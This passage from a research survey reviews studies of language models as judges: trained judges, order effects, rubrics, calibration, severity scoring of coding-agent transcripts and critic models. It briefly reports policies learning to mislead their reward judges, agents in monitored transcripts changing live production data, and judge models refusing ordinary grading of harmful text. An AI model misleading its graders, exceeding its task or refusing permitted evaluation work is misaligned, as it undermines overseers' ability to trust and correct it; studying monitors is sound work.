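Training can raise a judge's score by helping it recognise more correct answers or by making its verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. In Whitehouse and colleagues' JudgeBench results for an 8B model, most of the improvement was in consistency. The share of pairs the model judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, while its average accuracy in a single order rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%. Before training, the model had strongly favoured one position, with 67.4% of its verdicts right in one order and 42.3% in the other.

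Training raised accuracy on Frick and colleagues' much larger set of right and wrong answers from 54.7% to 59.2% for the 8B model and from 65.7% to 72.9% for the 70B model. The judge sees each pair in only one order, so this gain can't come from greater consistency between orders. Training therefore does make a judge better at recognising correct answers. Agreement with human votes rose by four points for the 8B model but only from 65.9% to 66.3% for the 70B model.

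### A reward model and the model it came from

JudgeBench appears to contain the best evidence that training can improve judging separately from general capability. Skywork's reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, chose the correct answer 62.3% of the time, while the plain Llama model scored 40.9% as a judge. The reward model writes no reasoning, yet it came within two points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tan and colleagues conclude that training can turn a weak model into a specialised judge of a stronger one.

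However, the two figures are not comparable. The reward model scores each answer on its own and would get 50% by guessing, while the plain judge has to pick the correct answer in both orders and would get only 25%. If both recognised the correct answer in some pairs and guessed in the rest, the reward model would have recognised it in 25% of pairs and the plain judge in 21%. The 21% estimate would be higher if the plain judge tended to favour one position, because its guesses would then seldom be correct in both orders.

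Whitehouse and colleagues ran a fairer test by having the plain Llama 3.1 8B score each JudgeBench answer alone. It gave the correct answer the higher score in 46.3% of pairs and tied in 26.9%. Breaking the ties at random would bring its accuracy to about 60%, just over two points below the reward model. Most of the 21-point gap therefore seems to come from the format.

Skywork also trained a judge from Llama 3.1 8B that, like the plain model, compares two answers in writing. Under the two-order rule it scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for the plain model, a difference of 44 correct pairs. Twenty of these were on knowledge questions, 16 on mathematics, eight on reasoning and none on coding. The reward model didn't help with code either, scoring exactly 50%. Some of the 44 may again reflect a gain in consistency. The prompt matters too, since the plain model scored 32.3% with Whitehouse and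 colleagues' prompt and their slightly stricter rule.

Training a model to judge does not guarantee that it will judge well. JudgeLM-33B, a fine-tuned version of an older and weaker chat model, scored 35.7% on JudgeBench despite having four times as many parameters as Skywork's 8B judge.

### Whether solving and judging improve each other

If judging is a separate ability from solving problems, training a model to solve problems should improve its judging only a little. DeepSeek made it possible to test this by training Llama models on 800,000 of R1's chains of reasoning, starting from the same base models as J1. Whitehouse and colleagues compared these models with J1 on several benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style.

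| Model | Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 54.7 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | 58.4 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
| Trained to judge (J1) | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | 71.1 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| Trained to judge (J1) | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

Learning to reason like R1 improved scores on the first two benchmarks at least three quarters as much as training to judge did, but it brought no improvement on JudgeBench. The need for consistency may explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because the same models improved on another benchmark that required a correct verdict in both orders. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning learned from solving problems transfers to judging, since developers mostly train open reasoning models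 on problems, not verdicts. R1, a general reasoning model, scored 68.9% on JudgeBench, well above the 70B version of J1, though R1 is almost ten times as large.

There is less evidence on whether learning to judge makes a model a better solver. The main results for J1 and JudgeLRM cover only judging. The earlier experiment with Hamiltonian cycles suggests that when answers are quick to check, a model can get better at judging without getting better at solving. Alpaca-30B did improve at both, but it had trained on answers and verdicts together. It would be more informative to train a general chat model only on verdicts and then measure how many problems it could solve.

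### How long a trained judge stays useful

A judge trained on answers from current models will later have to judge answers from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with olympiad-style mathematics problems and, as a second test, exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The mathematics answers came from four older or smaller models, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and five stronger ones, which solved 42 to 50%. Each pair to be judged contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

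The researchers trained three judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) in three ways: with supervised fine-tuning, with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour good judgments over bad ones, and with both. They trained each judge once on answers from the weak models and once on answers from the strong ones, then tested it on problems it hadn't seen. A verdict counted only if it was right whichever answer came first.

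All nine judges trained on weak authors' answers did worse on strong authors' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on the mathematics problems. Retraining on strong authors' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained with supervised fine-tuning alone gained the least, at most 2 points.

Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on strong authors' answers than on weak authors', which suggests that outdated training contributed to the drop. This result would be surprising if the drop came only from strong authors' mistakes being harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found they are. A mismatch between the training and test answers explains both the drop and the retrained judges' results. The mismatch does less harm in the other direction, as the retrained judges stayed within about 3 points of the old ones on weak authors' answers. Further training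 an existing judge on newer answers also reduced the drop for all three models tested.

Judges had more trouble with unfamiliar questions than with unfamiliar authors. When Singh and colleagues compared new answers to questions from the training set with answers to new questions, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 cases. The average difference was almost 5 points and the largest was 10.2. Judges seem to remember something about the training questions, perhaps the correct answers. If so, some of their apparent judging skill is knowledge of those questions. The study did not include judges trained by reinforcement learning, so J1 and its successors might hold up better or worse over time.

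### Trained judges as a source of rewards

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also a poor guide to how well a judge can train another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard for good judgment. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then used each judge's scores as rewards to train three small chat models, and scored the resulting models with GPT-OSS-120B.

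Before training, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 models agreed more with the standard when they reasoned, and the smallest often skipped its reasoning. After training, the judges without reasoning agreed with the standard nearly as much as those with it. The two kinds of judge differed much more as sources of rewards. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from their own judge, while their scores from the standard began to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges also scored highly with the standard, and did better still when the judge reasoned for longer. A 4B judge with reasoning was a more useful source of rewards than a 14B judge without it.

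A fixed test can miss this difference because it contains ordinary answers. Training keeps pushing a model towards whatever its judge overrates, so a fault that affects few answers at the start can affect most of them by the end.

Liu and colleagues first trained the reasoning judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then trained them with reinforcement learning. They found the imitation step essential. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the judges to format their replies properly, cutting the share of malformed replies from 5–10% to under 1%. Giving non-reasoning judges a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B did not make up for their lack of reasoning.

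The high scores are not proof of better answers, however, because the models trained against reasoning judges still learned to mislead them.

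## Tests of instruction following, consistency and calibration

A model that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it badly, because grading also requires applying someone else's criteria. The judge has to follow the grading instructions in its own prompt and recognize whether an answer followed the user's instructions.

### Noticing a broken instruction

LLMBar, released in 2023, was the first benchmark to test whether a judge notices that an answer subtly departs from the user's instruction. Each item pairs such an answer with one that follows the instruction. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer also has some superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, measured how well 11 models reproduced LLMBar's labels. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on the natural pairs and 0.58 on the adversarial ones.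 Gemini 1.5 fell much further, from 0.79 to 0.29. If the better answer comes first half the time, these kappas correspond to an accuracy gap between the two models of under 3 percentage points on the natural pairs and more than 14 on the adversarial ones.

ReIFE (2025) extended the comparison to more combinations of judge and prompt, but like LLMBar it tested verdicts on whole answers. Graders now often split a request into criteria and check each one. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges check individual criteria. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a real model's answer and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

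Models supplied the labels. Four strong judge models first checked each answer against its whole list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The four then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. The criteria they now agreed on became the easy set. The rest became the hard set, which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 labeled after reading the four judges' reasoning.

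GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84% on the easy set to 56% on the hard one, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 90% to 76%. On the hard set, o3 scored highest at 85%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 56%, close to guessing, while the older o3-mini scored 70%, so the ranking does not simply follow the models' general strength.

o3's lead means little, because o3 helped to set the labels. The labels also matched human annotators on only 85% of a sample of 160, so a judge that agreed perfectly with people would score about the same as o3. And the hard set contains only items on which strong judges disagreed, which lowers scores by design.

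Some weaknesses were specific to one model. GPT-4o was right on 61% of the criteria about the order of items, while GPT-OSS-120B was right on 95%. Pan and colleagues suggest leaving format checks to ordinary programs.

### Uneven agreement across tasks

Bavaresco and colleagues tested models on LLMBar as part of JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items. (JUDGE-BENCH is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench.) Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human raters. The table gives kappa for some of the datasets. The last column shows how well individual raters agreed with the combined human verdict, for datasets where several people rated each item.

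| What the judge assessed | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar, natural) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | – |
| The same, adversarial pairs | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | – |
| Whether a summary is true to its source (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 | – |
| Replies in a conversation (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
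| Whether a conversation is safe (DICES-990) | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o judged summaries about as well as an individual person did. On the Topical Chat replies it barely beat chance, although the human raters agreed reasonably well with each other. GPT-4o's kappa for safety was negative, meaning it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Models sometimes refused sensitive items or wrote an explanation with no verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those replies with random ones. That pulls kappa towards zero but would not make it negative, so the models' verdicts and the raters' seem to reflect different standards for what is unsafe.

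No model was best throughout. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B tied at an average kappa of 0.28, but Mixtral beat both on grammar. This is further evidence that judging is not a single skill, at least in models of that generation. Step-by-step reasoning and reworded prompts did not systematically improve the results.

Every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts on items with graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that models and non-experts both rely on surface features. But experts and non-experts largely rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain the result.

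### Obeying the grading prompt

A judge's own instructions usually specify a format for the verdict, and a program may be unable to read a verdict in any other format. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) started with 37 chat models, most from 2024 and early 2025, and narrowed them down in stages. The first stage required each model to return its explanation and verdict in JSON, a standard data format. Seven models did so in fewer than 90% of their replies, and six of those had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets, so the researchers adapted their program to handle this.

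The other 30 models judged samples from eight small datasets on subjects such as harmful advice, leaked personal data and truthfulness. Each model worked with five prompts:

- a basic prompt;
- a version that asked for the verdict before the explanation;
- one with detailed criteria;
- one that asked for a chain of thought;
- one that asked the judge to assess its own work.

Twelve models and three prompts (basic, detailed and chain of thought) were then tested on all 534 items. GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did better with the more complex prompts, while most smaller models did better with the basic or detailed prompt. One annotator supplied all the labels, and one dataset has only 34 items, so small differences in scores mean little.

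Models made format errors again on more complicated material. One dataset consisted of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering a forbidden request. With the chain-of-thought prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly formatted only 74 to 85% of their replies correctly on it. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o sometimes refused to judge harmful text, and content filters blocked so many requests to o1, o1-mini and o3-mini that Biskupski and Kleber had to drop all three. On another dataset, some models broke the instruction to answer only "similar" or "not similar" by answering "somewhat similar", though that may have been the better description.

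Most of the 12 finalists formatted about 99% of their replies correctly, so the ability to follow a format can't explain much of the difference in how well they judge. This fits the weak correlation between IFEval scores and judging performance among the strongest models.

A judge can return a well-formatted verdict without following the rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers renumbered a rubric's levels without changing their descriptions. For example, 1 might now mean "excellent" and 5 "poor", instead of the reverse. A judge that goes by the descriptions should pick the same description as before, even if its number has changed.

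Verdicts vary a little from run to run, so the researchers measured the disagreement between two runs with the original numbers and subtracted it from the disagreement after renumbering. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, renumbering caused at least as much disagreement as simply repeating the run, and it affected every judge to some extent. Judges seem to carry over a tendency to give high numbers to good answers.

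### Accuracy and uniformity

Rubrics often list many criteria, and a judge may assess them less well together than separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even for the same answer. Pan and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on a sample of their items. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

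| How the judge worked | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list at once, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole list at once, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion at a time, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion at a time, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

The test probably exaggerates the benefit of judging each criterion separately, because Pan and colleagues had already removed every criterion on which their four judges agreed when shown the whole list. The remaining criteria were the ones for which showing the whole list works worst.

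Judges also agreed more closely under the stricter procedure, in which they took one criterion at a time and reasoned about it. Three judges estimated what share of its instructions Qwen2.5 7B had followed. Their estimates ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o) when they saw the whole list and did not reason, and from 62% to 74% under the stricter procedure.

Accuracy and uniformity improved together in this case, but judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 92 wrong verdicts by the decision model Jev Noul on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Three language models that used the same rubrics gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. The median verdict of the three was rarely more accurate than the most accurate single judge, and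 on one dataset it was 12.8 points worse. The shared rubric may explain the agreement, but similar training or a wrong label would produce the same pattern.

The wording of a criterion can also influence verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a rubric, without the answer, can partly predict a judge's verdict. Some of this predictability is harmless, since some criteria are easier to meet than others, but a judge may also be relying on the wording instead of assessing the answer.

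A more detailed rubric seems to improve verdicts when it supplies something the judge lacks and can use, as one did for safety questions in Jayarao and colleagues' test. But most of Biskupski and Kleber's smaller models gained little from extra guidance, and official marking rules did not settle the Thai bar examiners' disagreement.

### Order effects

The standard test of consistency is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. In a simple model, d is how much better answer A looks to the judge than answer B, and b is a bonus the judge gives to whichever answer comes first. The judge picks A if d + b is above zero when A comes first, and if d − b is above zero when B comes first. The verdict changes only when d lies between −b and b, so changes should be common when the judge sees little difference between the answers.

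Norman and colleagues' results fit this model. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 8% to 25%. The shares of the two best judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead fell by about two fifths. These two judges could usually tell which JudgeBench answer was right, whereas the choice in many MT-Bench pairs is only a matter of taste.

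Norman and colleagues also measured position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. It was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. The preference for longer answers, a well-known fault of judges in 2023, had almost disappeared. The correlation between verdicts and length was below 0.011 for every judge, although the researchers tested only one prompt.

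### Repeatable judges that disagree with people

Running the same prompt several times measures a different kind of consistency. Most judges give nearly the same verdicts each time at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

A judge can be highly repeatable and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Qwen3 8B came close to this. It had the highest repeatability in Norman and colleagues' study (0.992), the largest position bias and one of the lowest scores on JudgeBench. Biskupski and Kleber also found that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, repeated itself more reliably than GPT-4o. When they asked judges to review their own first verdicts, nearly all got worse.

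*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared the repeatability of judge models' scores with human ratings. GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judge models running on a local computer each scored every answer three times with a fixed rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
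| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over human scores, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, so people could easily see how the answers differed. Both judge models are small and dated, and current models would probably do much better.

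The last two rows show that most of Llama's error was leniency. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove the excess but leave the correlation at 0.275, because shifting all scores equally doesn't change how they vary.

A judge's scores can also conflict with its own direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23.3% of pairs judged by Llama 3.1 70B. A major cause is the five-point scale, which produces many ties like those Landesberg found with GPT-5.

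Wang and colleagues address this by calculating an expected score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score for both is 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced conflicts to 14.9%.

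Llama's comparisons also couldn't be fitted into a consistent ranking in 15.2% of the small groups tested. In most of these cases, it rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but A different from C. This isn't necessarily irrational, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Breaking ties with the judge's probabilities reduced the share of inconsistent groups to 4.4%.

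### Correcting a lenient judge

Leniency and poor calibration are separate faults. A judge that accepts any answer with at least a 30% chance of being right is lenient, but its confidence estimates may be accurate. A strict judge that reports 99% confidence in every verdict but is right 70% of the time is badly calibrated.

Leniency does not ruin an estimate of a model's accuracy if the judge's error rates are known. Solving Collot and colleagues' formula for the author's true accuracy, x, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

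x = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge accepts 74% of a model's answers, and it accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, the model's true accuracy is (0.74 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 62%. Lin and colleagues' judges accepted up to 22 percentage points too many answers on average, so their scores would need a correction of about this size.

However, estimating the judge's error rates requires answers labelled by people. In the example, if both rates are estimated from 200 labelled answers, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Ignoring the judge and counting how many of the 200 answers are correct gives a standard error of only 3.4 points.

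More generally, the variance of the correction is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of simple counting, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The correction therefore has lower variance than counting only if ρ² is above one half. By Dorner and colleagues' theorem, this can happen only if the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. A method that makes full use of both labels and verdicts would reduce the standard error in the example to about 2.7 points.

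*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for small numbers of labels. It estimates the judge's error rates and the judged model's accuracy together, but limits the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled answers. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately cut it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

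Reusing error rates from another author saves labeling but can reintroduce the bias. Suppose the judge in the example accepts 55% of a new author's wrong answers instead of 40%. If that author is also right 62% of the time, the judge accepts 80% of the answers, and the old correction estimates that 72% are right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a judge's error rates on each author before applying one correction to them all. In Zhou and colleagues' results, these rates did differ between authors, with the TNR falling steeply for stronger ones.

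Correcting for leniency does little to improve individual verdicts. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that rescaling judges' scores to match human scores raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 on another.

Statistically removing differences in severity shows how much other disagreement remains. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) modelled each score for a news summary as the result of the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty. It did this separately for eight people and for 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The paper also measured how hard each case was to judge, using the size of the part of the score that these three factors did not explain. On this measure, people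 and models correlated at only 0.145. People's sense of which cases are difficult is therefore a poor guide to which of these models' judgments need checking.

### Severity scores for coding agents

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as judges of 2,904 transcripts of AI coding sessions. An editing model had planted a failure in each transcript, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, and the judges rated its severity from 1 to 10. In this study, calibration means how close a judge's rating is to a reference score, not how accurate its stated confidence is.

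Claude models tended to give low scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash high ones. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but gave it 2 because the run had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7.

In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2. Sonnet 4.6 matched it, but GPT-5.5 scored the session 7 despite noting that the token carried few privileges. The judges identified mostly the same facts but weighted them differently. A constant adjustment would not correct either model's scores, because each was close to the reference in one case and 5 or 6 points off in the other.

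Opus 4.8 was best at ranking transcripts, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, while GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate absolute scores, with an average error of 0.90 points. Accurate ranking is enough for choosing the 50 worst sessions to review, but a rule that sends every session scoring above 8 to a person needs accurate absolute scores.

Asking the same model again barely reduced its error, because repetition cancels random variation but not bias. Averaging GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85 points. The improvement is small, and Apollo Research measured it on the same data it used to choose the best pair. Combining models from one family helps less because their errors are similar, with a correlation of 0.78 for the most similar pair of Claude models.

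Failures to follow instructions were the hardest for most judges to score. The reference scores came from several models that were told which failure had been planted. Apollo Research refined that process until it matched the researchers' own view in 99 of 100 cases, but a judge may still do well partly because it resembles the models that produced the reference scores.

### Stated confidence

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how well a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To compute it, evaluators group verdicts by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a judge states 90% confidence in 100 verdicts and gets 70 of them right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

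In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for a verdict and a confidence level on each JudgeBench pair. Nearly all the models were overconfident. The table gives the results for seven of the models in per cent. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals a judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident at every level.

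| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77 | 12 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 12 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 26 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 39 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 30 | 70 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20 | 74 | 95 |

Across all 14 judges, calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises (rank correlation −0.92). The last column suggests that most judges give a confidence of 80 to 95% however often they are right. Accurate judges have smaller errors mainly because their accuracy is closer to the confidence that nearly all the models give.

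The scoring may make the judges look more overconfident than they are. Mistral Nemo's 20% accuracy is far below the 50% that guessing would give on a single verdict, which suggests that a judge had to be right with the answers in both orders to get credit. Other measures of confidence did no better for GPT-4o. Its calibration error was 39 points for stated confidence, 45 when Tian and colleagues used the probability of its answer, and 47 when they ran it ten times and counted how often it gave the same verdict. A judge that makes the same mistake every time counts as fully confident on this last measure.

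People can recalibrate a judge by fitting a curve that maps its stated confidence to its actual accuracy, but the curve may not work for a new task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 judges state the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summaries. All but one of the judges had at most 9 billion parameters.

The raw probabilities of the eight main judges had an average squared error of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Correcting them with a common type of curve fitted on a different task made them worse in 34% of transfers. A simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task made them worse in 9%. Afrin and Shihab tested each transfer on only 24 items, so individual results are noisy.

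### Calibration as a solver and as a judge

Models have similar trouble estimating their own ability to solve problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) covers 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of solving a conjecture, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. It gave a higher chance to a conjecture it solved than to one it didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random numbers.

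*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests calibration when models solve problems rather than judge answers. Across 15 models and 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model that is well calibrated when answering questions is also well calibrated, or more accurate, as a judge. A good test would collect each model's confidence in its own answers and in its verdicts on other models' answers to the same questions. It would also have to control for accuracy, because accuracy strongly affects calibration error in Tian and colleagues' results.

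A judge's calibration on its own answers may not carry over directly to its judgments of another model's answers. Take the re-solving judge from the theory section, which solves 70% of problems and seldom makes the same mistake as an author who is right 60% of the time. Suppose the judge is correctly 70% confident in its own answers. When the author's answer matches its own, the answer is right 97% of the time, but when the two differ, the author is wrong only 68% of the time. The judge should therefore be much surer when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one, and to know this it needs to estimate the author's accuracy as well as its own.

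## Studies of critique: finding and explaining errors

Even a judge whose confidence is well calibrated can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a problem that asks for the whole number n, from 0 to 180, for which cos n° equals cos 568°. A model correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then used the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which omits the minus sign before the second cosine, and missed the right answer, 152. A judge might reject this solution because of the false rule, or because it wrongly rejects the subtraction that gave 208°. Both verdicts would count as correct, but someone who revised the solution using the second critique would change a correct step and keep the faulty one.

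Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people read a sample of critiques from an earlier benchmark that scored each critique by its verdict alone. In this sample, a right verdict did not indicate a good critique. The verdict was right 81.3% of the time, but the readers rated only 68% of the critiques with right verdicts as good, compared with 78% of those with wrong verdicts.

Newer tests of proof checking therefore score a judge's verdict separately from its identification of the errors. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports binary accuracy, for telling valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy, which also requires the judge to name the first wrong step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives a critique 1 point for an exact match with the annotated errors, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor one and nothing for a wrong verdict.

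### What a model detects and what it states

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad but not explain why. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI proposed a way to measure this gap. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, to estimate whether a summary had a flaw, and to write a critique of it. One critique pointed out that a summary had placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. Each model learned all the tasks together, so it had the same knowledge when writing a critique as when writing a summary.

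They compared three quantities:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person rates how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins. Invalid criticisms count as least serious.

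The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right, so G is 0.60. Both answers are right in 36% of pairs, and exactly one is right in 48%, which are the mixed pairs. If the model's own estimate identifies the right answer in 95% of mixed pairs, D is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.95, or about 0.82. Suppose also that its critiques name the real flaw in only 40% of wrong answers, and that people dismiss every invalid critique. People then have to guess in the other 60% of mixed pairs, so they choose the right answer in 70% of all mixed pairs, and C is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.70, or about 0.70. The CD gap of about 0.12 comes from flaws that the model detected but did not state.

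The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3SAT puzzles, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, it stayed about the same across model sizes. It may have shrunk with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was reversed on reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault.

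A positive CD gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and failed to state it. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise the style of a careless writer and rate the answer lower without having found any flaw. A negative gap can arise because the critic, unlike the discriminator, can suggest flaws it has little confidence in and let a person check them.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. People found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without help and in 78% with the model's critiques. When a writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, the share of readers who found it rose from 27% to 45%. The writers judged about the same share of the readers' criticisms valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so the readers were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

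### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic worked on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code.
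3. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to earn high scores from it.
4. In use, a search generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it criticised.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they did not know some of the software libraries.

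This experiment helps separate critique from general capability, because CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it was compared with began from the same checkpoint. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, and it favors CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, but it found more real bugs and invented fewer than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

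The critic also worked outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reader had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second reader without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

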